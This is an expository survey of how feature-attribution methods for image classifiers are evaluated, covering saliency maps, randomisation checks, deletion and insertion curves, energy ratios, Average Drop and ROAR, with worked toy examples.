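# Testing whether explanations identify the features a model uses: ROAR, energy ratios and related measures

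## What a feature attribution claims and why the claim is hard to check

A feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, a score for how much it contributed to a machine-learning model's output. People compute these scores because a neural network gives an answer without reasons, and reading through its millions of learned numbers does not show which parts of the input mattered. An attribution method is a procedure for computing the scores for a trained model. There are many such methods, and Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that each gives a different explanation of the same prediction, so people need a way to tell which to believe. Most tests either remove the highest-scoring features and observe what the model does, or measure how much of the score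 falls on a part of the input that should matter.

Sankaran's course notes *Saliency Maps* (2026) work through an example with a photograph of a cockatoo. The model is ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A trained classifier is a function with fixed internal numbers that takes in pixels and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. The input here is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and the model correctly gives its highest score to class 89, a kind of cockatoo. Sankaran then uses an attribution method to compute one number for each of the 50,176 pixels and draws the numbers as a heatmap of the same shape as the photograph, called a saliency map.

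A bright patch on the bird's head amounts to a claim that the network classified the image as a cockatoo because of the pixels there. The claim is about the network, and Sankaran explicitly requires the map to reflect the trained model and not merely the structure of the image. Maps that meet this requirement can be useful. Sankaran cites a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee in which networks classified chest radiographs as COVID-19 or healthy. The saliency map was bright on a hospital's tag in the corner of the film, and the tag was correlated with the diagnosis.

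### The attribution methods

A handful of methods come up again and again in the testing literature. Write $S_c(x)$ for the score that the network gives class $c$ on input $x$. The gradient method measures how fast that score would move if one input value $x_i$ changed by a tiny amount:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient with a single backward pass through the network. A colour pixel has three values and therefore three gradients, and they kept the one with the largest absolute value.

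A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the trouble with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing the output depends on. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any feature (for images, usually a black picture), moves in a straight line to the real input and accumulates the gradients along the way:

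$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the score for $x$ is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

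*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduces guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass. Networks of this kind contain many rectifiers, units that let positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Guided backpropagation blocks the backward signal at a rectifier whenever the rectifier's input or the gradient arriving from above is negative. The resulting pictures are sharp, but Springenberg and colleagues say they no longer show a true gradient.

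Raw gradient maps, by contrast, look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that no person could tell apart. They added random noise $\eta_j$ to the input $J$ times, computed a map for each noisy copy and took the average. Two variants combine the same noisy maps differently:

$$\mathrm{SmoothGrad}_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} g_i(x+\eta_j)$$

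$$\mathrm{SmoothGrad\text{-}Squared}_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} g_i(x+\eta_j)^2$$

$$\mathrm{VarGrad}_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \big(g_i(x+\eta_j) - \mathrm{SmoothGrad}_i\big)^2$$

These differences affect the scores. A pixel whose gradient is +3 in one noisy copy and −3 in another gets 0 from SmoothGrad and 9 from SmoothGrad-Squared. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines VarGrad as the variance of the noisy maps, which equals SmoothGrad-Squared minus the square of SmoothGrad. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared therefore nearly coincide where the noisy gradients average to about zero. When *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested SmoothGrad-Squared, the method had no publication of its own and was the default setting in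 the public SmoothGrad code. All three methods also work with integrated gradients or guided backpropagation in place of $g$.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works further up the network, at the last convolutional layer. This layer holds a stack of small grids, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, then takes the weighted sum of the grids and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for some common networks.

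### Looking right and being right

Sankaran compares a gradient map and an integrated-gradients map of the cockatoo image, sees that the bird stands out more clearly with integrated gradients, and concludes that the plain gradients must have been close to zero on pixels that mattered. That may well be true, but the inference assumes that the network used the bird's own pixels to recognise it, which is what a saliency map is meant to find out.

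An attribution is plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person, and faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model relies on. Selvaraju and colleagues describe faithfulness as the ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned. They expect a trade-off between the two properties, because a perfectly faithful explanation would be the full description of the network, which nobody could understand.

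When a model is right for a strange reason, the most plausible attribution map may not be the faithful one. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes an image classifier that recognised boats by the presence of water and trains by the presence of rails. Suppose two attribution methods each produce a map for a photograph of a ship at sea, one bright on the hull and the other bright on the waves. The second map is the faithful one for this classifier, though almost anyone would prefer the first. It is also the useful one, because it lets a user anticipate that the classifier will probably miss a boat on a trailer.

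The same classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark. Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors, as in the title of *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. According to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), roughly a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, carry the watermark in the lower left corner, and removing it makes the classifier fail. This failure is stronger evidence than the heatmap, because a bright patch in the corner could have been an oddity of the attribution method.

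A map can also look plausible while depending very little on what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues took Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output end and working down, and recomputed the maps at each step. The guided backpropagation maps did not change however many weights were replaced, because they were tracing the input image. The paper also reported worrying similarity between the maps before and after randomization for other methods, but Adebayo and colleagues soon replaced it with a larger study. In Sankaran's account of that study, the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the check while guided backpropagation fails.

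Sankaran repeats the exercise on the cockatoo with integrated gradients. Randomising the top block of layers makes the bird visually disappear from the map and lowers the map's rank correlation with the original to 0.55 (1 would mean the same ordering of pixels, 0 no relation). The correlation then stays near that level, and is 0.51 once the randomising has reached the first convolution, so a good part of the ordering survives in a network that has lost nearly everything it learned. One likely cause is the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the formula, which copies the photograph's light and dark areas into the map. Smilkov and colleagues warn that multiplying by the input can produce an edge where the underlying gradients have none.

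Randomising the weights can detect a method whose maps do not depend on the model, but it cannot rank the methods that pass, because a map may depend heavily on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### No list to check against

We can't check the map directly against the features that the network used, because nobody has a list of them. As Hooker and colleagues point out, anyone who knew what was important to the model would have no need to estimate it. In machine learning, a person can usually check a model's answer, for example by looking at a photograph to confirm that it shows a cockatoo, but they can't tell from the photograph which pixels moved the score.

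Early researchers judged attribution maps by eye. Smilkov and colleagues, citing the lack of ground truth, inspected 200 images for what they called visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object rather than the background. This tests whether a map looks plausible, and it would penalize a faithful map of a classifier that relied on water in the background. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might accurately show how the network decides.

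Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because every empirical test they could think of mixed up artefacts from altering the data with faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. Under one axiom, for instance, a feature must get a non-zero score if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the prediction differs too. The axioms rule out some methods but still leave more than one to choose from. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to $x_1$, the smaller value, which sets the output. Shapley-Shubik, a method from cost-sharing theory, attributes half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two somewhat subjective.

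The function in this example is fully known and has only two inputs, yet there is still no single fact about how much each one "contributed". For a network with 150,528 inputs, the list is missing partly because we lack information and partly because nobody has made the question precise. A test of attributions has to make it precise, and different tests do so differently.

### Changing the input, or trusting a region

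One way to check a map is to change the input and see how the model's output changes, as in the example of the horse and the watermark. If the map is faithful, removing the pixels it ranks highest should reduce the model's performance more than removing other pixels.

A pixel cannot simply be absent, though. The network expects 150,528 numbers and will treat whatever it receives as a picture, so the tester has to write something in. The number that goes in is the replacement value: the mean colour of the dataset, black, a blur of the surroundings, random noise. The record of which features the tester removed is the mask. With a mask $m$ that holds 1 for each removed feature and 0 for each kept one, and replacement values $r$, the altered input is

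$$\tilde{x}_i = (1 - m_i)\,x_i + m_i\,r_i$$

No replacement value $r$ is neutral. For example, replacing pixels with black removes nothing from a black bird. Gevaert and colleagues cite work by Tomsett and colleagues (2020) in which the choice between zeros and random noise greatly affected attribution methods' quality scores.

Altered pictures also differ from those the network was trained on. Such a difference between training and test data is called a distribution shift, and it can ruin a model's accuracy by itself. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a larger relative of the cockatoo classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the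 original network failed mainly because they were unlike its training data. For this reason, Hooker and colleagues' procedure ROAR (Remove And Retrain) trains a new model after each removal.

A fall in accuracy means little by itself, because deleting pixels at random also causes a large one. Hooker and colleagues therefore compared each attribution method with a random ranking of the features, which any useful method should beat. They added a stricter comparison, a Sobel filter, which ranks pixels by how close they are to an edge in the picture, without using the model.

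The other way to test a map without a list of the features the model uses is to compare it with a region that is known or assumed to matter. A person draws a box around the object, and the tester calculates how much of the attribution lies inside it. Measures of this share are called energy ratios. Nothing is removed from the input, so the test needs no replacement value and causes no distribution shift, but it does depend on choosing the right region. Sundararajan and colleagues object that context can legitimately matter, citing an image of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf beneath. If a classifier recognizes ships by the water around them, its most faithful map would score near zero against a box drawn around the ship. To avoid this problem, some researchers build the images themselves. Yang and Kim (2019), whose method Gevaert and colleagues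 describe, pasted objects into background scenes and trained models to classify either the object or the scene, so they knew where the object was and which of the two each model had been trained to name.

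## Deletion and insertion tests: removing features without retraining

A deletion test needs a trained model, an input and a feature attribution for that input. The tester ranks the features by score, overwrites the highest-ranked ones and runs the unchanged model on the altered input. The tester then repeats this with the next few features, keeping the earlier ones overwritten. Plotting the model's output against the share of features removed gives a curve, and the area under or over the curve summarizes it in one number. If the attribution ranked the features the model relies on near the top, the output should drop early.

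### From flipped pixels to areas under curves

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, ran an early version, pixel flipping, on black-and-white pictures of digits. Let $r_1, r_2, \dots$ be the pixels from the highest score to the lowest, and $x^{(0)}$ the original picture with pixels coded 0 or 1. Step $k$ flips one pixel and leaves the rest alone:

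$$x^{(k)}_{r_k} = 1 - x^{(k-1)}_{r_k}$$

They also flipped the pixels that counted against a wrong answer. Flipping the pixels that counted against an 8 in images of a 3 eventually made the classifier label them as 8s. When they flipped the pixels that counted against a 9 in images of a 4, the score for 9 rose only moderately, and the result looked like a noisy blob on a stick rather than a clean 9.

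A colour pixel has no opposite to flip to. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore replaced blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, most relevant block first. Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. With $f$ for the score of the predicted class, $L$ for the number of steps and angle brackets for the average over all images,

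$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

A larger AOPC indicates a better map. Samek and colleagues took 5,040 images from each of three collections and removed 100 blocks from each image, or 15.7% of its area. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which the same researchers had introduced, produced the best maps. It passes the output score back through the network layer by layer while keeping the total constant. Gradient maps did worse than a random ordering on the SUN397 collection but at first did better than random on MIT Places, although the classifier was the same. Samek and colleagues attributed this to differences between the SUN397 images and the classifier's training data.

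The versions in most use today come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. Their deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels go to zero, all the way to a blank image. If $n$ steps empty the picture, the usual trapezoid rule gives

$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)})+f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

A lower deletion score is better. AOPC is the starting score minus the average height of the curve, so on the same curve a high AOPC and a low deletion score mean nearly the same thing. The insertion score uses the same formula, but the tester starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in order of importance, so a larger area is better.

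Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion and a constant value for deletion. If the tester restores an oval region onto a plain canvas, the classifier may label it a balloon. A blurred canvas avoids the sharp edges that create such shapes. Blur does not work for deletion because a good classifier fills in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

On ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-50, RISE, the attribution method introduced with these tests, scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE computes a pixel's importance by blacking out random parts of the image and averaging the model's output over the copies in which that pixel is left visible. The deletion test uses almost the same operation, which probably helps RISE's score.

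Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, used a one-step variant. They multiplied the image by its saliency map, which dims whatever the map marks as unimportant, and compared the class score on the full image, $y_j$, with the score on the dimmed one, $o_j$. Over $N$ images:

$$\mathrm{Average\ Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,y_j-o_j)}{y_j} \qquad \mathrm{Average\ Increase} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[o_j>y_j]$$

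An image whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 contributes a drop of 25% to the Average Drop. If the score rises from 0.8 to 0.9 instead, the image contributes a drop of zero and is counted as an increase. A lower Average Drop is better. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, had an Average Drop of 36.84%, compared with 46.56% for Grad-CAM.

### Two rankings of five patches

Take a toy model that looks at five patches of an image, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and computes

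$$f(x) = 0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.1x_4 + 0.1x_5$$

In the picture being explained, patch 1 is mid-grey (0.5) and the others are white, so the score is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9. Attribution A ranks the patches 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Attribution B ranks them 2, 3, 4, 5, 1. The tester runs the test twice, removing one patch at a time, first by painting it black and then by painting it mid-grey, the average brightness of the imaginary dataset.

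| Ranking and replacement | None removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, black | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.310 |
| B, black | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.530 |
| A, grey | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.785 |
| B, grey | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.735 |

When removed patches are painted black, A wins easily. When they are painted grey, B wins, because patch 1 is already grey and painting it changes nothing. Neither result is an error, since patch 1 adds 0.4 to the score relative to black and nothing relative to grey. Integrated gradients would give patch 1 those same values with black and grey baselines, so removing features by painting them black favours attribution methods that also use a black baseline.

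There is no agreed reference value for replacing removed features. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) lists three proposals: an input on which the model's output is about zero, the mean of the training data, and a value that a generative model fills in.

### Lost information or an unfamiliar picture

The toy model is linear, so removing a feature lowers its score only if that feature was adding to the score. A real network can also fail because it wasn't trained on photographs with parts removed, as happened with Hooker and colleagues' ResNet-50. The deletion curve doesn't show which of these caused the drop.

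This distribution shift probably lowers some methods' curves more than others, which can bias comparisons between methods. Some maps mark one compact region and others mark thousands of scattered pixels, and removing these damages the image in different ways. Petsiuk and colleagues designed RISE to mask coarse, soft-edged areas because masking pixels independently may have adversarial effects, where slight changes in pixel values change the score a lot. But when a map marks scattered pixels, the deletion test does mask pixels independently.

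*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and Mcmillan, 2025) scored eleven attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet images with the VGG-16 classifier. Integrated gradients, which produces speckled maps, had the best deletion score (0.039, against 0.102 for Grad-CAM) and the worst insertion score (0.098, against 0.453). A likely reason is that overwriting scattered pixels ruins fine texture across the whole image, while the same pixels on an otherwise blank image don't form anything the network can recognise. If so, both scores depend heavily on how the marked pixels are spread out, and either score alone would give a very wrong idea of the method.

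*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues in an appendix that deletion is more trustworthy than insertion, because deletion starts from the real image and stays close to it in the early steps, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image, which in that paper is black. It also reports that spread-out maps score better on insertion, since they bring in secondary evidence sooner, and that sharp maps score better on deletion.

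Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, looked for the shift in the network's internal representations. They ran both tests on 100 pictures of birds with a ResNet-50 and plotted the representations in two dimensions, alongside those of 500 unaltered pictures. With 40% of the image masked, the representations were already well away from those of the unaltered pictures. Blurring also moved them away, but less, which supports Petsiuk and colleagues' choice to start insertion from a blurred image. Distances in such a plot are only a rough guide, and the plot can't show whether the shift changed which attribution method scored best.

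Defenders of the deletion test can accept much of this criticism. The test is run on the model that the attribution is meant to explain, whereas ROAR and other procedures that retrain evaluate a different model. If a deployed classifier's output drops sharply when certain pixels are overwritten, that is a fact about that classifier, even if another classifier's output would have held steady. The test also does not require a person to judge which features should matter, as comparing an attribution with a hand-drawn box does.

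The deletion test also takes little computation. Removing 224 pixels at a time from a 224 by 224 image takes 225 runs of the model and no training. Samek and colleagues needed about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation for two configurations with 5,040 images each, including ten repetitions of the random colours. Unlike ROAR, the test can score a single map. A doctor deciding whether to believe the heatmap for one scan needs such a score, provided it is reliable.

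### How far the scores agree with each other

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used methods from psychological testing to check such metrics. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and computed maps for all 10,000 test images with four attribution methods: the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, deep Taylor decomposition (which spreads the output score backwards through the network) and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values). They used a Sobel edge detector as a control. They removed up to 100 pixels per image, replacing them with either the dataset mean or random colours.

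When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input ranked highest under mean replacement and SHAP ranked highest under random colours, so the reversal in the five-patch example also happens with a real network. They then removed the least relevant pixels first, where a good map should keep the output high. The ranking reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition in front and gradient times input last. The edge detector, a control that doesn't use the model, therefore scored better than methods that do. They attribute this to the edge detector giving its lowest scores to large areas of uniform colour, where filling with the mean removes little information useful for classifying the picture.

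To measure consistency from one image to the next, they treated each image as a judge who ranks the attribution methods, and computed Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement they observed between the judges and $D_e$ the disagreement to expect by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often treat anything under 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it owed something to the edge detector's regular place at the bottom. Without the edge detector the highest was 0.37, and with random colours as well it was 0.13 for the same test.

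A low alpha may reflect real differences between images rather than a faulty measure. If one attribution method is better on frogs and another on trucks, even a perfect measure would rank them differently from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores varied by class, but they say they cannot separate the effects of the model, the attribution method and the measure. They present their results, which come from one small network, as an illustration that such measures can be unreliable, not that they always are. Still, for this network, the average ranking is not a reliable guide to the ranking on the next image. The averages had very narrow confidence intervals because they covered 10,000 images, and papers that report only averages do not show how much results vary between images.

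Some of the disagreement may not come from noise. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine two measures from research on text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after deleting the words that an explanation selects, and should be large. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words, and should be small. Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 0.9 for being negative. Without the word "dull" the score is 0.3, and with "dull" alone it is 0.4. Without "refund" it is 0.6, and with "refund" alone it is 0.8. "Dull" does better on comprehensiveness (a fall of 0.6 against 0.3), and "refund" does better on sufficiency (a fall of 0.1 against 0.5). Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible and argue that the idea of faithfulness does not settle which comparison should count,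 so users have to justify their choice by the purpose of the explanation. Deletion and insertion differ in much the same way.

### Ranks without values, and a map of almost nothing

Deletion and insertion use a saliency map only to rank the pixels. Gomez and colleagues stretched the values of one map in several ways that preserved this ranking. The resulting maps ranged from a broad glow to a few bright spots, but all had the same deletion and insertion scores. A person would draw quite different conclusions from these maps about how much of the bird in the image mattered to the model.

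To take the saliency values into account, Gomez and colleagues proposed correlating each area's saliency score with the change in the class score when that area is masked or revealed. On the bird pictures, the correlations for attribution methods applied to a ResNet-50 were between 0.31 and 0.57 for masking and between −0.12 and −0.04 for revealing. Random saliency values would give about the same correlations for revealing. Gomez and colleagues don't count this against the methods, since nobody had designed them to meet this standard.

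Bhatt and colleagues had a related measure, which removes random groups of features instead of following the ranking. For random sets $S$ of a fixed size, with $\phi_i$ for the attribution of feature $i$ and $x_{[S]}$ for the input after setting the features in $S$ to a reference value,

$$\mu = \underset{S}{\mathrm{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{[S]})\Big)$$

This also needs a replacement value and produces inputs unlike the training data. When Tomsett and colleagues tried a version that changes one pixel at a time, every method's average score was close to zero.

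Average Drop does use the values, but a trivial map can exploit it. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) shows this with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except in the top-left pixel, where it is 0. Multiplying an image by this map removes only that pixel, so the model's score barely changes. Over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15, compared with 26.13 for Score-CAM, the best real method, and 66.42 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Its Average Increase was 45.51, compared with 5.92 for Grad-CAM (higher is better). Both measures therefore rank a map that highlights nearly the whole image as the best explanation.

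The deletion test correctly ranked Fake-CAM below Grad-CAM on VGG-16, with scores of 32.87% and 11.12% (lower is better). Nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels have the same importance value, so they are deleted in an arbitrary order. The insertion test, where higher is better, wrongly favored Fake-CAM on VGG-16, by 35.70% to 19.56%, but correctly favored Grad-CAM on the other five networks in the study.

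To fix this, Poppi and colleagues combine Average Drop with two other quantities, coherency and complexity. Coherency is high if the map stays the same when the method runs again on the dimmed image, and complexity is high if the map marks much of the image. Fake-CAM also has perfect coherency, so only the penalty on complexity excludes it. That penalty assumes that a model relies on a small part of the image, which might be false for a classifier that recognises ships by the sea around them.

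### Removing whole segments, and optimising for the score

Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing one of them often changes nothing. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, dealt with this by cutting each image into coherent segments with a standard algorithm. IROF, short for iterative removal of features, ranks the segments by their mean attribution, replaces them one after another with the dataset's mean colour, and divides each class score by the original score so that images become comparable. With $x_j^{(l)}$ for image $j$ after the removal of $l$ segments, the result is the average area over the curve:

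$$\mathrm{IROF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{AOC}\left(\frac{f(x_j^{(l)})}{f(x_j^{(0)})}\right)_{l=0}^{L}$$

Rieger and Hansen judged their measure, IROF, by how clearly it separates an attribution method from random removal. For gradient maps on forty images, a paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.0000036 with IROF, 0.0087 with Samek and colleagues' procedure and 0.043 with single pixels set to the mean. When they filled the segments with black instead, IROF's p-value rose to 0.12, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. The paper states that all its p-values are below 0.05, but two in its table are not, both with black. So removing segments makes the test more sensitive, but the result still depends on the replacement value.

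A sensitive measure can also be wrong. On a network for diagnosing skin diseases, a Sobel edge filter scored 30.3 on IROF, ahead of integrated gradients at 29.2 and plain gradients at 25.7. The score doesn't show whether those two attributions were worse than an edge detector for this network or whether edges happen to pick out segments whose removal disrupts its predictions.

Zhang and Mcmillan tested these metrics further by searching directly for the map with the best insertion curve. They made the curve differentiable so that an optimiser could adjust how much of each pixel to keep at five levels of removal. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the resulting maps had an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method, but their deletion score of 0.207 was the worst in the comparison. The maps looked like noise, which is weak evidence of a problem on its own. Stronger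 evidence is that the optimiser also produced attributions for 93% to 98% of all-black images, depending on the network, even though these images contained nothing to explain.

Zhang and Mcmillan argue that the optimiser finds pixels that produce the right answer through activations the network doesn't normally have. In VGG-16, activations in the last feature layer deviated from those for the original image more than six times as much as when the optimiser had to keep activations near their original values. Three of their four ways of imposing that constraint reduced the black-image failures to 0.4% or less on all four networks tested. The fourth, which only stops the optimiser from suppressing neurons that were active, still failed on about 94% of black images with AlexNet and 95% with VGG-16. One of the successful versions also had better insertion and deletion scores than Grad-CAM on both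 ImageNet networks, so a method can score well while keeping activations normal, but a high insertion score does not guarantee that activations are normal.

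## ROAR: removing features and retraining the model

ROAR removes features as a deletion test does, then trains new models on the altered data and measures their accuracy. It first appeared in a 2018 workshop paper, *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues), and Hooker and colleagues published the full version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019. They reasoned that the better a ranking of features is, the more accuracy should fall when the top-ranked features are removed, even after retraining.

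### The procedure

For an image classifier the steps are these:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Compute an attribution for every training image and every test image, using the score of the class that the classifier predicts.
3. Rank the pixels within each image from the highest score to the lowest.
4. In every image, replace the top fraction $t$ of the pixels with the channel mean, which is the dataset's average red, green and blue.
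5. Train a new classifier of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
6. Do step 5 five times and average the accuracies.

Hooker and colleagues did this for $t$ = 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. At 90%, a 224 by 224 image keeps about 5,000 of its 50,176 pixels. Each image has its own ranking, so different images lose different pixels.

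Write $A(t, g)$ for the average accuracy after removing the fraction $t$ that attribution method $g$ ranks highest. Lower is better, and a method beats the random control at that fraction if

$$A(t, g) < A(t, \text{random})$$

Nobody knows in advance how far accuracy ought to fall, so only the comparison between rankings at the same $t$ carries weight.

The new classifier has to start from random weights because of the replacement value. Hooker and colleagues argue that a value is uninformative only if it occurs in the training data and is independent of the label. Flat specks of average colour were absent from the original classifier's training data, but they appear in every image of every class in the new classifier's data, so it can learn to ignore them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy, ranks ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it explicitly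 controls for this distribution shift.

If accuracy falls well below the random control, the removed pixels probably contained information about the class that the remaining pixels lacked. A small fall could mean either that the removed pixels were useless, and the ranking was therefore poor, or that they were useful but redundant, and the new classifier found the same information elsewhere in the image.

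The same steps apply to tabular data, except that the same columns are removed from every sample. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for such data, averages the attributions over all training samples to rank the columns, then replaces the top columns with their training means. One of its datasets has 30,000 credit-card customers and 23 columns, so removing 5% of the features means removing about one column. The paper summarises the results for 0% to 50% removal by the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is again better. This test evaluates one ranking for the whole dataset, so an attribution method could do well on it while being wrong about most individual customers.

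### Sixteen features, four of them informative

To check that retraining does what they wanted, Hooker and colleagues built a small dataset in which they knew which features held information about the label. Each example has 16 features, which they generated as

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

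Here $z$ is a random number that determines the label, and $\eta$ is a random number unrelated to the label. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four places, so only the first four features depend on $z$. The vector $\mathbf{d}$ sets how much $\eta$ contributes to each feature, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a little separate noise. Because of the division by 10, the $\eta$ term is typically much larger than the $z$ term.

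The model is a least-squares fit, the standard method for fitting a straight line, extended to 16 inputs. Hooker and colleagues compared the correct ranking, which puts the four informative features first, with a random ranking and the correct ranking reversed. The reversed ranking is the worst possible, so a good test should give it a bad score.

Without retraining, the worst ranking looked good because accuracy fell quickly as the tester removed the twelve features that contain no information about the label. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all twelve, or 75% of the features, had been removed, and dropped only when the tester began removing the informative features.

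A version with three features shows how this can happen. Let

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{10} + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \frac{z}{10} + 2\eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

A model that computes $10(x_1 - x_3)$ gets exactly $z$ and is always right. The third feature contains no information about the label, but the model uses it to cancel the nuisance in the first. If we replace $x_3$ with its mean, which is zero, the same model computes $z + 10\eta$. The nuisance is now much larger than the signal, and the model is right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A new model trained without $x_3$ can compute $10(2x_1 - x_2)$, which also equals $z$, and is always right.

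So the deletion test was right that the original model in this example relied on $x_3$. A ranking that puts $x_3$ first is bad only if "important" means holding information about the label that other features can't replace, which is what ROAR measures.

The flat stretch up to 75% also shows why the procedure uses several values of $t$. When features are redundant, accuracy may not change until every copy of some piece of information has been removed, a limitation that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge.

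### The experiment on photographs

The main experiment used ResNet-50 classifiers and three photograph datasets: ImageNet (1.28 million training images), Food 101 (75,750 training images of dishes) and Birdsnap (47,386 training images of birds). Hooker and colleagues tested the gradient, integrated gradients (with a black baseline and 25 steps) and guided backpropagation. They also combined each of these with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, using 15 noisy copies of each image. They made 540 altered datasets, including those for the two controls and both directions of removal.

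Removing random pixels from ImageNet images reduced the retrained model's accuracy surprisingly little, even when 90% of the pixels were removed. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so the 5,000 or so that remain hold about as much information as a 71 by 71 thumbnail, which is often enough to recognise what is in the picture.

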